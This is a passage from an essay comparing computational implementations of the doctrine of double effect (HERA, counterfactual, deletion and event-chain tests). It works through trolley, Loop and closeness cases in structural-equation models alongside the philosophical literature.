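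A further clause requires the agent to wish that it did not have to perform an act that has bad effects. The 2017 simulations left this clause out because it needs counterfactual reasoning. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) splits the clause into a desire that the situation were different and a belief that the agent would not perform the act in a different situation. This counterfactual describes the agent's attitude, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya use one to decide whether a harm is a means.

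### When deletion gives the wrong answer

Deleting a person removes everything he did as well as what happened to him. The following variant of Switch is invented for this comparison and does not come from their paper. The lever is locked until the control room receives a radio warning. The workman on the side track sees the runaway trolley and radios a warning, which releases the lock. The bystander pulls the lever, the five live and the workman dies. The equations are:

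- Lock released := Warning radioed
- Trolley diverted := Lever pulled × Lock released
- Five saved := Trolley diverted
- Workman dies := Trolley diverted

His death does no more to save the five than the death in the original case. If we set Workman dies to 0, Trolley diverted is still 1 × 1 = 1 and the five are still saved. Both HERA and the counterfactual test class his death as a side effect. But if we delete every statement that mentions the workman, we also delete "the workman radios a warning". The lock then stays on, the trolley continues along the main track and the five die. The deletion test therefore classes his death as a means and forbids pulling the lever.

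The error depends on the wording of the model. Suppose the modeler writes "the control room receives a warning" instead of "the workman radios a warning". The statement no longer mentions the workman, so it is not deleted, and the five live without him. His death is now a side effect, and the act is permissible. A utilitarian would pull the lever under either wording, since one death is better than five, so the verdict conflicts with utilitarianism only when the statement names the workman.

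The deletion test can also miss a means. In Foot's essay, a fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of the cave while floodwater rises behind him. The others have a stick of dynamite. Suppose the model includes the facts that the leader is stuck in the exit and that people can walk out of an unblocked exit. Deleting the leader unblocks the exit and lets everyone else walk out, so the deletion test classes blowing him up as a side effect of their escape. HERA and the counterfactual test would leave him stuck and cancel only his being blown up. The others would then drown, so those tests would class blowing him up as a means. If the modeler instead records "the exit is blocked" as a separate fact that does not name the leader, that fact remains after the deletion, and the deletion test gives the same answer as the other two.

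Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and offer it as a first attempt. They mention a problem that arises when a cause and its effect share an object. If someone hits a window with a bat, deleting what the blow involves removes the window as well as the bat. A missing window cannot break, so the absence of a break is little evidence that the blow causes one.

They also sketch a simpler definition for programs that plan a sequence of actions. An effect is a means to a good if some action in the plan requires that effect and a later action produces the good. Because this definition relies only on the order of the actions, if a plan is to feed the cat and then put out a fire, having cat food would count as a means to putting out the fire.

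### Following the chain of events

Berreby and colleagues reject counterfactual dependence as a definition of causing because of a familiar puzzle about two children with rocks. Suzy throws hers and shatters a bottle, and Billy was ready to throw his if she did not. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a but-for cause, yet she is plainly responsible. Berreby and colleagues' program follows the chain of events that actually took place, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle and Billy never throws.

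The modeler lists the facts that hold at the start and the events that can happen, and gives each event preconditions and effects. Some events are actions, which an agent must perform. Others are automatic and happen as soon as their preconditions hold, unless another event takes priority. An event causes the facts it brings about, and a fact causes an event if the event occurs and the fact is one of its preconditions. The program joins these causal links into chains.

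Prevention needs its own definition because a prevented event never happens and so cannot appear in a chain of actual events. One event prevents another if:

1. it ends a fact that the other event needs, either directly or further back in the chain that would have led to it;
2. all the other preconditions of the prevented event hold;
3. the prevented event does not occur.

The second requirement brings back some counterfactual dependence, because it is meant to ensure that the prevented event would otherwise have happened. The account of causing drops but-for reasoning because of the bottle puzzle, but the account of preventing keeps a form of it.

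An event is undesirable if it ends a fact that the modeler has listed as someone's right, such as being alive. The program forbids an act if it causes one undesirable event that prevents another. Parallel rules cover harms that cause something good, and acts that do harm by preventing something good.

The program represents Switch and Footbridge in one scene. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, and five people are on section 4. One person is on section 3 of the side track, and an onlooker stands on a bridge. The agent can either throw the switch or push the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track. Two events happen automatically. In a run, the train moves forward one section. In a crash, it hits and kills the people on its section, then stops.

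If the agent throws the switch, the train runs along the side track and crashes into the one person at time 4. According to the program, throwing the switch prevents the crash with the five, and it is not undesirable because it kills nobody by itself. The crash on the side track is undesirable, but it prevents nothing, because the train is already on a track that does not lead to the five, so the act is permissible.

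If the agent pushes the onlooker, the train reaches section 2 and crashes into him at time 2. The crash ends the train's presence on section 2, so the train cannot go on to section 4, where the five still are. The crash with the onlooker therefore prevents the crash with the five. Both crashes are undesirable, and the push caused the first, so the program forbids the push.

In the published record of the switch run, the train is in two places for one step. At time 0, the switch moves it to section 0 of the side track, but the ordinary run event also moves it to section 1 of the main track. The copy on the main track then goes no further because another event takes priority. The duplication does not affect the verdict, but if that copy had kept moving, it would have hit the five.

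Berreby and colleagues hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is morally neutral apart from its results, so the verdict against pushing does not depend on marking the push itself as bad.

They also merge the means condition with the condition on intention, treating an event as a means exactly when it is intended. This fits Foot's view of intended means, but it leaves out harms that someone intends without using them. If a bystander throws the switch partly because he wants the workman dead, their account would still classify his act as permissible, whereas HERA and the program by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would classify it as forbidden if the modeler stated that intention.

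The event-chain program avoids the deletion test's mistakes. Even when the workman has radioed the warning, the crash that kills him prevents nothing. In the cave, the explosion that kills the leader also clears the exit, and the others could drown only while it was blocked. If the model treats the explosion and its effects on the leader as one event, that event is undesirable and prevents other undesirable events, so the program forbids it.

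Later versions returned to counterfactuals as an additional check. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018) first trace the actual events and then compare the result with alternative scenarios. They check whether the outcome would still have occurred if the agent had acted differently, and whether it was avoidable at all. They also distinguish causing an automatic event from enabling another person's choice. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action, but Pat causes the harm.

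The 2018 program also treats a failure to act as having effects, opposite to those of the action. Failing to turn off a light causes it to stay on. Likewise, a bystander who leaves the switch alone causes the train to stay on the main track, and so causes the deaths of the five. In HERA's model of Switch, by contrast, refraining causes nothing. Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) continue this line of work with a framework that puts the models of action, causality and ethics in separate modules.

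### A benefit that nobody aimed at

The tests also differ over which good results matter. In another invented case, the bystander throws the switch to save the five, and the workman on the side track dies. He was a registered donor, and his corneas later restore a stranger's sight. The bystander knew this might happen but did not act for that reason. The death is still a side effect of saving the five, and the extra benefit hardly makes throwing the switch worse.

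We can add the benefit to HERA's model of Switch, where c1 is the workman's death and c2 is the death of the five, with one more equation:

- c3 := c1 (the stranger sees if the workman dies)

If the bystander throws the switch, then c1 = 1, c2 = 0 and c3 = 1. Setting c1 to 0 gives c3 = 0, so the death (c1) is a but-for cause of the stranger's sight (c3). The death has a utility of −1 and the sight has a utility of 1, so something bad is a means to something good, and HERA forbids throwing the switch, which it permitted in the model without c3. A utilitarian permits the act in both models, and adding c3 raises the total utility of the direct consequences from 4 to −1 + 5 + 1 = 5.

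The deletion test and the event-chain test have the same difficulty. Without the workman there are no corneas, so the deletion test counts his death as a means to the stranger's sight. In the event-chain test, the crash leads to a transplant, so if the modeler lists sight as a right, an undesirable event has caused a desirable one. Both tests then forbid the act. The counterfactual test permits it because the modeler has named saving the five as the goal, and the five would have lived even if the workman had survived.

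The models already list what the agent intends, so we could avoid this result by restricting HERA's means condition to good consequences on that list. The bystander intends to save the five and not to restore anyone's sight, so the act would pass. HERA would still forbid the care robot's lie, because the robot intends Mr. Smith to become healthy and the false belief is a means to that.

The table compares the tests. The last three rows use the first version of each altered story, in which the model names the workman who radioed and the leader who is stuck.

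| | HERA | Counterfactual | Deletion | Event chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main inputs** | equations, utilities, intentions | rules, possible background facts, one harm, one goal | logical statements, utilities, obligations | events with preconditions and effects, rights |
| **A harm is a means if** | something good fails when the harm is set to 0 | the goal fails when the harm is made false | something good fails when the people and things involved are deleted | the harmful event causes a good event or prevents a bad one |
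| **Result of the means test** | pass or fail on one of five conditions | the counterfactual is true or false | pass or fail on one of several clauses | "impermissible" if a rule applies |
| **Intention** | listed for each act | only the goal | derived from an obligation, or stated separately | merged with the means test |
| **Published verdicts** | Switch permitted, lie forbidden | tactical bombing permitted, terror bombing forbidden | switching permitted, pushing forbidden | switching permitted, pushing forbidden |
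| **Workman who radioed** | side effect | side effect | means | side effect |
| **Caver in the exit** | means | means | side effect | means |
| **Donated corneas** | means | side effect | means | means |

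## Being hit or dying: which variable carries the harm

Each of these tests starts from a finished model, so whoever builds the model must first decide whether "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are one variable or two. In Footbridge, that decision can reverse HERA's verdict. Lindner and colleagues did not include Footbridge among their 2017 examples, so the models below are new, but the definitions in their paper are enough to work out the verdict.

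The first model uses a single variable, k, for the whole event in which the trolley hits and kills the man:

- k := push
- stop := k (the trolley stops)
- f := ¬stop (the five die)

As in Switch, the one death is worth −1 and the five deaths −5, and the corresponding survivals are worth +1 and +5. The push and the stopping of the trolley are worth 0. The agent intends to push and to save the five, so his set of intentions is {push, ¬f}.

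If he pushes, then k = 1, stop = 1 and f = 0. Conditions 1 to 3 hold because the push is neutral and he intends something good and nothing bad. Condition 5 holds because the direct consequences total −1 + 0 + 5 = 4. To test condition 4, we set k to 0 and leave push at 1, which gives stop = 0 and f = 1, so the five die. The rescue therefore depends on k, which has a negative value, so condition 4 fails and pushing is impermissible under HERA.

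The second model separates the impact, h, from the death, d:

- h := push (the trolley hits the man)
- d := h (the man dies)
- stop := h
- f := ¬stop

Now d is worth −1 and h is worth 0. If we set d to 0, then h and stop are still 1 and f is still 0. The five survive whether or not the man dies, so his death is a side effect. The rescue depends on the impact, but the impact has no negative value, so condition 4 is met. The total is 0 − 1 + 0 + 5 = 4, as before, and HERA permits pushing. A utilitarian scores pushing at 4 and standing still at −4 in both models. Splitting one variable therefore removes the disagreement about whether the agent may push.

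The second model is hard to dismiss as a trick, because the man's weight stops the trolley and would do so even if he survived the impact. Both sets of equations fit the story, so we can't choose between the models by checking them against the world.

We can restore the first verdict by giving h a value of −1 as well. The rescue then depends on something bad, so condition 4 fails and HERA forbids pushing. But the model now counts the harm to one man twice, and the total falls to −1 − 1 + 0 + 5 = 3. With five lives at stake, this makes no difference to condition 5. If the trolley threatened only two people, the double counting would lower the total from −1 + 2 = 1 to −2 + 2 = 0, and pushing would fail condition 5 too.

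A modeler could instead treat the impact as a small additional harm, worth −1 on a scale where a death is worth −100. That is enough to forbid pushing, because condition 4 depends only on whether a value is negative. For the same reason, the condition can forbid acts that nobody objects to. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives the example of summoning someone for jury duty, which harms her by restricting her liberty. If her confinement in court has a value of −1 and the trial cannot go ahead without it, HERA forbids the summons however much good the trial does.

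### The problem of closeness

Philosophers noticed the difficulty long before anyone programmed double effect. Foot imagined her trapped cavers pleading, "We didn't want to kill him ... only to blow him into small pieces." She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but struggle to say how close an effect must be to a person's aim before it counts as part of that aim. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

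Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, sets out the problem for Footbridge. Suppose a person intends only the expected consequences that explain why he acts. The agent on the bridge then intends the man to be in front of the trolley and to stop it. The man's injuries do not help explain the push, since the agent would be happy if the man were miraculously unhurt. On this account, the agent only foresees the death, like the bystander in Switch.

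Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about terror bombing. The bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. We can add this to Pereira and Saptawijaya's model with one new variable:

- Civilians killed := Civilian target hit
- Civilians seem dead := Civilian target hit
- Enemy terrorized := Civilians seem dead

Setting Civilians killed to 0 no longer affects the enemy, so the war still ends. The deaths are now a side effect, so the counterfactual test permits the raid it originally forbade.

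Delaney (2006) replies in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* that something has to make the civilians look dead. The bomber could have used holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill the civilians. On this view, the second equation should be "Civilians seem dead := Civilians killed", which makes the deaths a means again.

Correcting an equation does not help with a case that Delaney takes from Mark Johnston. An enemy in an impregnable fortress can see only screens that show whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets, and will surrender if the screens show explosions. The explosions kill the civilians and change the screens, but the deaths have no effect on the screens, so no correct equation leads from the deaths to the surrender. The split model of Footbridge has the same structure, since the impact both stops the trolley and kills the man.

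### Counting close effects as intended

Delaney himself argues that some effects are so close to the chosen means that the agent must intend them too. In one version of this view, Johnston's bomber has a single complex intention to detonate the weapons and kill the civilians. In the version Delaney prefers, a rational bomber who intends the explosions must also form a separate intention to kill, even though he regrets the deaths.

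Either version can make HERA forbid the push. If the agent has a single complex intention, that is a reason to merge h and d back into k, and condition 4 then fails. If the intention is separate, we can keep the split model and add d to what the agent intends, giving {push, d, ¬f}. Condition 4 is still met, but condition 2 fails because u(d) = −1.

The modeler still has to know when two effects are so close that intending one counts as intending the other. Certainty cannot be the criterion, because the bystander in Switch is equally sure that the workman will die but does not intend his death. Delaney admits that nobody has replaced the feeling of closeness with a precise standard, which is why he gives the idea only qualified support. He also warns against "backsolving", or deciding first whether an act is permissible and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to match. Someone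 who did this with HERA would be choosing the list of intentions to produce a verdict they had already reached.

People may do this without noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joshua Knobe found that we are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when we disapprove of it. The encyclopedia's example is an agent who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. The causal structure is the same as in Switch, but many of us may be more willing to say this agent intended the death.

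William FitzPatrick, whose account Simon Fitzpatrick describes, holds a stricter criterion, on which an agent who intends one state of affairs also intends another if the first constitutes the second rather than merely causing it. He argues that being in front of a moving trolley in a way that stops it constitutes being hurt, whereas throwing a switch only causes someone to be hurt. But a structural equation does not distinguish constituting from causing, so the modeler would have to mark the difference separately.

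Bennett's criterion, as Delaney reports it, is whether an ordinary person can conceive of one effect without the other. Nobody knows how to put a man back together after blowing him to pieces, so this criterion would merge the explosion and the death in Foot's cave. Surviving a collision with a trolley is much easier to imagine, so the impact and the death in Footbridge would remain separate, and HERA would permit the push.

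Merging variables can also forbid too much. McMahan describes someone whose only defense against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. The burning stops the attack and kills the attacker:

- Attacker burned := Flame-thrower fired
- Attacker dies := Attacker burned
- Attack stops := Attacker burned

These equations have the same form as the split model of Footbridge. Followers of Aquinas permit the defense because the defender needs only to incapacitate the attacker, and HERA also permits it if only the death has a negative value. If we merge the burning and the death, HERA forbids the defense. A modeler who merges the two effects in Footbridge but not here needs a reason, and the innocence of the man in Footbridge is a reason from outside the causal model.

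Delaney applies closeness even where contact with the victim does nothing to achieve the goal. He says double effect forbids shooting through a hostage to hit the terrorist who is holding her in front of him. In a causal model, the bullet would still reach the terrorist if the hostage were not there, so her injury is a side effect even if the impact has a negative value. To get Delaney's verdict from HERA, the modeler must add the hostage's death or injury to the list of intentions.

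The closeness problem remains open. Stuchlik (2021) says in *The Closeness Problem* that a criterion of closeness is extremely difficult to specify. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, an article in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, argues that the strongest form of the objection is an unsolved dilemma.

### Involving the victim in a plan

Warren Quinn tried to do without closeness. He accepted that the terror bomber may not intend to harm anyone, but pointed out that the bomber certainly intends his bombs to hit the civilians. Quinn called it "direct agency" when someone deliberately involves a person in something, the involvement serves his purpose, and harm comes to the person from it. We can turn this into a rule for causal models. An act is harmful direct agency if it causes an event e such that:

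1. e happens to a particular person;
2. the good that the agent intends depends on e;
3. a harm to the same person depends on e.

In the split model of Footbridge, the impact meets all three requirements. If the man is not hit (h = 0), the five die and he lives, so both the rescue and his death depend on the impact. The rule therefore counts the push as direct agency, even though h itself has a utility of 0. In Switch, the workman's death depends on the trolley hitting him, but the rescue does not, so throwing the switch is not direct agency.

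Dividing the events more finely does not help the pusher. Even if we separate "the man is in the way" from "the trolley crushes him", the rescue and the death both still depend on his being in the way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought direct agency could be justified, but that it required a greater benefit than indirect agency. A program that follows his view would therefore raise the threshold for proportionality rather than forbid the act.

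HERA cannot apply the rule without additional information. Lindner and colleagues list as a limitation that their models "do not contain agents explicitly", and a variable such as h is not linked to any person. If the modeler adds these links, the wording of a variable can again change the result. Suppose that in Switch the survival of the five depends on a variable called "the trolley is on the side track", which concerns no particular person. If the modeler instead called it "the trolley is heading for the workman", it would have the same value in every option but would now concern the workman. Since both his death and the rescue depend on it, Quinn's rule would treat throwing the switch as direct agency.

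The rule also catches innocent acts. In an example of McMahan's, you ask your wealthy uncle to run out in the rain and close your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him, and it does. The equations are:

- Windows closed := Uncle outside
- Uncle dies := Uncle outside × Lightning

Since Lightning = 1, both the closed windows and the death depend on his being outside. The errand therefore counts as harmful direct agency.

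Quinn avoided such results by limiting his doctrine to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. Asking a relative to close a window violates no right. McMahan then changes the story so that you send your uncle out hoping that lightning will kill him and you will inherit his money. The request still violates no right, so Quinn's doctrine does not forbid this either. HERA's original conditions would forbid it, because you intend the death and the inheritance depends on it.

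Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe a case that the restriction should excuse but does not. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam there, so he tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse. Sam drives off to hear the music, and a drunk driver kills him. Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and both his plan and Sam's death depended on Sam's leaving, but Jack was hardly aiming at anything evil.

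One could reply that the harm must come from the precise aspect of the involvement that served the agent's purpose. Jack needed Sam out of the library, not on the road. But then the terror bomber can say that he needed the civilians to seem dead, and that seeming dead did not harm them. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn needs a criterion of closeness after all.

McMahan's revision applies a stronger presumption against an act if the agent intends some effect on a person and believes that this effect is sufficient for significant harm to that person, or for a high probability of it. The agent on the bridge intends the impact and believes that it will kill the man, so the presumption applies to pushing. It also applies if you hope for the lightning, since you intend it to strike your uncle, but not to the innocent errand, because you believe the risk is tiny.

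A program using this rule would need the agent's beliefs and a link between each variable and a person. It would also need McMahan's exceptions, which he calls nullifiers. These include consent, guilt and the victim's moral duty. The duty exception explains why the court may summon its juror.

### Why deleting the victim is unaffected

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the split encoding in their simulations, assigning −1 to a person's being dead and 0 to everything else, including anyone's position on the track. When only the death has a negative value, as in the split model, the push does not violate HERA's ban on harmful means, but it does violate the means clause in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program.

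The two tests differ in how much they remove. HERA can cancel the man's death and leave his body on the track. The deletion test removes every statement about him, so the impact disappears along with the death and nothing stops the trolley. Even if the modeler divides the event into ten stages instead of two, the test removes all ten because each one still involves him.

Fitzpatrick reads Quinn's account as a similar test of whether the plan requires the victim's involvement. He thinks this fits people's judgments better than the closeness account he considers, but the evidence is mixed. In a case by Joshua Greene, the agent can redirect a second trolley into a man standing next to an alarm. The collision would kill him and set off the alarm, which would cut power to the whole network and save five people from the first trolley. A strong majority of participants approved, even though the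 plan requires the man's involvement as much as the plan in Footbridge does.

### Badness in the impact, the death or the act

Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, focuses on what an agent accomplishes rather than what he intends. An agent accomplishes whatever in the world fulfills his plan. In Pruss's example, a rich man will save a million lives if you kill the first mammal you see in his zoo, which turns out to be the zookeeper. Even if you intended only to kill a mammal, you have also accomplished the zookeeper's death, because the mammal's death and the zookeeper's death are the same event.

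On this view, a causal model should merge two variables when they describe the same event. The impact and the death in Footbridge remain separate. Pruss argues that the man dies because his body absorbs the trolley's energy, and that a cause is never identical to its effect. The pusher therefore accomplishes the impact but not the death, and double effect does not condemn him for the death.

Pruss still thinks that pushing is wrong, because it accomplishes a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. Turning the trolley accomplishes only that it takes a certain path, which is dangerous only because someone happens to be there. So a modeler has a reason to assign a negative value to the impact in Footbridge but not to the trolley's path in Switch. But this doesn't fully solve the problem of double counting. If the danger is bad because it leads to death, adding its value to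 that of the death counts part of the harm twice.

Consent matters when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. His body absorbs the blast, which saves them and kills him, so the equations match the split model of Footbridge. Pruss considers the soldier's act permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shelly Kagan objects that we would say someone who shoved the soldier onto the grenade intended the harm as a means, and that we should say the same about the soldier who jumps. HERA's equations do not distinguish jumping from being shoved.

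The modeler can also assign the negative value to the act, which Lindner and Möllney consider justified for anyone who thinks pulling the lever and causing the death are the same thing. Their "deontological principle", which permits any act that is not bad in itself, then forbids pulling the lever. The principle otherwise permits it, although many textbooks claim that deontology forbids it.

Fitzpatrick describes a version of the closeness account on which pushing the man is the same act as killing him, so the pusher cannot intend one without the other. By the same reasoning, throwing the switch is the same act as killing the workman, so the account implies that throwing the switch is wrong too.

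The table gives HERA's verdicts when the modeler puts the negative value in the same place in each story. Each act saves five people and leads to one death.

| Negative value on | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man | Jumping on the grenade |
|---|---|---|---|
| the death only | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| the impact, with or without the death | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| the act | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

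Many defenders of double effect would permit throwing the switch and jumping on the grenade but forbid pushing the man. No row gives that combination. A modeler can obtain it by putting the negative value on the impact in Footbridge and on the death in the grenade case, but the reason for the change is the soldier's consent, which HERA's models do not represent. Lindner and Möllney conclude from their own example that moral judgment depends on how people conceptualize a situation as well as on their principles.

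## The loop case

Thomson devised a third case, Loop, to show that the contrast between Switch and Footbridge is less clear than it seems. As in Switch, five people are on the main track and one is on the side track. But the side track rejoins the main track beyond the five, so an unobstructed trolley on it would come round and kill them from behind. The one person is so large that his body will stop the trolley. The question is whether the bystander may still throw the switch.

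Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley in Loop. She granted that some people feel more discomfort here than in Switch, but did not believe that an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference. Yet in Loop the bystander needs the man to save the five, because they would die if he vanished just before the trolley turned. Her vanishing test therefore gives the same result as it does for a surgeon who cuts up a healthy visitor and transplants his organs into five dying patients. She could find no plausible account of "using one to save five" that covers the surgeon but not the bystander in Loop.

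Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* presents the loop case as an objection to double effect. The five survive only if the trolley hits the man, so a bystander who turns it seems to intend that it hit him. Double effect would then forbid turning the trolley, so the doctrine is wrong if turning it is permissible.

### The collision as a means

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote Loop as a program of four rules. As structural equations, they are:

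- Trolley on side track := Trolley diverted
- Man hit := Trolley on side track × Man on side track
- Five saved := Man hit
- Man on side track := 1

The last line records that the man is already there. Setting Man hit to 0 also makes Five saved 0, so the collision is a means of saving the five, and double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

In a variant called Loop-Push, the side track is empty at first. The agent diverts the trolley and also pushes a large man onto the side track, so the last rule becomes Man on side track := Man pushed. Setting Man hit to 0 still leaves the five unsaved, so double effect forbids this plan too.

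In these rules, only the collision can save the five. For HERA, we can write a model that also shows the original threat from the front. Let a1 be throwing the switch, h the trolley's hitting and killing the man, and f the death of the five:

- h := a1
- f := ¬a1 ∨ ¬h

The symbol ∨ means "or". The five die if the bystander leaves the trolley on the main track or if the trolley does not hit the man. The utilities and intentions are the same as in Switch.

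If the bystander throws the switch, then h = 1 and f = 0 ∨ 0 = 0. As in Switch, the man dies, the five live, and the direct consequences total −1 + 5 = 4. To test condition 4, we set h to 0 and leave a1 at 1. Now f = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the five die. Their survival depends on something bad, so HERA forbids throwing the switch. A utilitarian throws it in both cases.

Thomson's extra bit of track appears in this model only as "∨ ¬h". If we delete that term, the second equation becomes f := ¬a1, the model is the same as for Switch, and HERA permits the act. Both equations give the same results for each of the bystander's options. Their results differ only if the trolley goes down the side track and misses the man, which never happens in the story. So someone who shares Thomson's doubt about the extra track is doubting that this possibility could matter so much. But a modeler who shares the doubt still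 can't leave the track out, because the shorter equation is false of Loop. If the man were not on the side track, the trolley would continue round to the five.

We can also reverse the verdict while keeping every equation true. If we separate the man's death from the impact and put the −1 on the death alone, as in the split model of Footbridge, the death becomes a side effect and HERA permits throwing the switch.

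The other two tests give the same answer as HERA's first. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulated scene becomes a loop case if the second track leads back to the first. If we then delete every statement about the person on the second track, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. Berreby and colleagues' event-chain rule gives the same result if the side track in their model leads back to the five. The crash with the one person ends the train's presence on that section of the side track, and the train would have had to be there to run on to the five. The five are still on the main track, and no crash with them occurs. The crash with the one person therefore prevents the crash with the five, just as the crash with the onlooker does in Footbridge. Throwing the switch caused the crash with the one person, so the program forbids it.

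### Acting because a harm will occur

So double effect can permit turning the trolley in Loop only if something other than the causal test is revised. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed revising how the doctrine treats intention. Her Doctrine of Triple Effect distinguishes effects that an agent intends, effects he merely foresees, and effects he does not intend but without which he would not act. It still forbids intending harm to an innocent person, but it may permit someone to act *because* a harm will occur, as long as he does not act *in order that* it occur.

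Kamm gives the example of wanting to throw a party for fun. It will leave a big mess, and you would not throw it if you had to clean up alone, but you foresee that your friends will feel indebted and help. She says you throw the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

Kamm describes Loop in a similar way. A trolley coming at the five from the front prompts the bystander to act. Turning it solves that problem but creates a new one, a trolley coming at them from the other direction. The collision with the man solves the second problem. The bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but his aim is to remove the first threat. To support counting two threats, Kamm imagines that the diverted trolley stops but presses a button, which starts a wagon that rolls towards the five until it hits the man and stops. Here the second threat is plainly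 a different object, and Kamm holds that Loop is morally the same as this case.

A common test of intention counts against her. If someone would decline to act because the act would not have a certain effect, the test says that he intends that effect. The bystander would not bother to turn the trolley if it were going to miss the man, so he intends to hit him. Kamm replies that the host passes the same test. She would cancel the party if her friends were not going to feel indebted, yet she does not intend their indebtedness. (This test concerns what the agent would choose to do. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual concerns whether the five would have lived.)

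In place of the counterfactual test, Kamm used three marks of intending that she took from the philosopher Michael Bratman. As Liao reports her version, a person who intends to bring something about:

1. looks for means of doing so;
2. pursues it, so that if one way fails he will try another;
3. rules out other intentions that conflict with it, if he is rational.

Kamm argues that the bystander shows none of these signs of intending to hit the man. He does not look for ways to hit him, but only notices that turning the trolley will do it. He also need not be willing to do anything more to make the trolley hit the man. If the turned trolley were going to jump over the man without an extra push, giving that push would show an intention to hit him, but someone willing to turn the trolley in Loop might refuse to give it. The bystander can also turn the trolley and then, without inconsistency,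 try to pull the man clear. If he fails, the five live. If he succeeds, they are no worse off than before, and they have had some chance of being saved.

In the model, a successful rescue sets h to 0 while a1 stays at 1, so f = 1 and the five die. Kamm is right that this is no worse for the five than leaving the trolley alone. But the rescue would prevent the only thing that could save them, so the bystander's plan to rescue the man conflicts with his plan to save the five, even if it does not conflict with any plan to hit the man.

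### Is there a second threat?

Liao's main objection is that nobody turning the trolley has the aim that Kamm describes, which is only to stop it hitting the five from the front. A trolley from behind would be as deadly and might even arrive sooner, so the bystander's aim is surely that the trolley not hit the five at all. The host in Kamm's party example, by contrast, can want to have fun and regard the mess as a separate problem.

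A causal model makes the oddity visible. We can give each threat its own variable:

- front := ¬a1 (the trolley comes at the five from the front)
- back := a1 × ¬h (it comes at them from behind)
- f := front ∨ back

Suppose the only good effect in the model is that the five escape the first threat. We assign values of 5 to ¬front, −5 to front and −1 to h, and list the bystander's intentions as {a1, ¬front}. Setting h to 0 brings the trolley round from behind, but front remains 0, so the good effect does not depend on the collision. The total value is −1 + 5 = 4, and HERA permits turning the trolley.

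If the man is not on the side track, h is 0 whatever the bystander does. If the bystander turns the trolley, it comes round and kills all five, yet he still gets 5 points for removing the first threat, and HERA still permits the act. This scoring leaves out what the bystander was trying to achieve. If we assign the value to the survival of the five again, the collision becomes a means again, and HERA forbids turning the trolley in Loop.

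Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, argues that turning the trolley neither removes nor reduces the danger to the five, if we leave aside the fact that hitting the man will stop it. The equation f := ¬a1 ∨ ¬h supports this, since with h held at 0 the five die whether a1 is 0 or 1. John Martin Fischer imagined shunting a trolley upward into its victim, and Otsuka agrees with him that it cannot matter morally whether the trolley goes up or to the right. Otsuka thinks Kamm failed to distinguish looping cases from Footbridge, and he very much doubts that anyone can succeed.

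Kamm's use of Bratman's marks also has problems. In one of Liao's examples, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains some he is fatally allergic to. You hadn't planned to kill him or looked for a way to do it, but you notice the chance and pass the tray. You would not try again if he decided not to eat. You clearly intend to kill him, yet you lack the first two marks. Likewise, a bystander could intend the trolley to hit the man without having looked for a way to do it or being willing to give the trolley an extra push.

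Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, finds the comparison with the party too loose. The friends' indebtedness gets the mess cleaned up but doesn't produce the fun, whereas the collision saves the five. He suggests a closer match, a party whose whole purpose is to teach the guests about reciprocity. That party cannot succeed unless the guests feel indebted, so it is less plausible that the host doesn't intend them to. Markoč also thinks that Kamm dismissed the counterfactual test too quickly, because the party shows at most that passing the test is not enough for intending something. He adds that Kamm herself no longer accepts triple effect.

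Liao asks why it should be any better for the bystander to act merely because the man will be hit than to act in order to hit him. Suppose you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of his company. You would not go if you had to pay, but you foresee that he will insist on paying. You are not dining with him in order to take his money, but you are taking advantage of his wealth. In Loop, the bystander likewise takes advantage of the man's being on the track, and the man, unlike the friend, gets nothing in return.

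A defender of double effect can reply to Thomson more simply by accepting that turning the trolley in Loop is wrong. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defines intention strictly, so that a person intends an effect exactly when it is his end or he believes it belongs to the causal sequence that will result in his end. The collision in Loop belongs to that sequence, so the definition leads toward this reply. The article keeps Kamm's distinction between effects that a person intends and effects that motivate him. It bases its defense of double effect on how acts form the agent's character, so the defense does not depend on intuitions about contrived cases. If Otsuka is right that Loop is no different from Footbridge, anyone who forbids pushing the man also has a reason to forbid turning the trolley.

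Quinn's version of double effect treats turning the trolley in Loop as harmful direct agency, because it involves the man in the rescue, but could still permit it if enough lives were at stake. This would not distinguish Loop from Footbridge, because in both cases one person dies and five are saved.

### Two programs that claim triple effect

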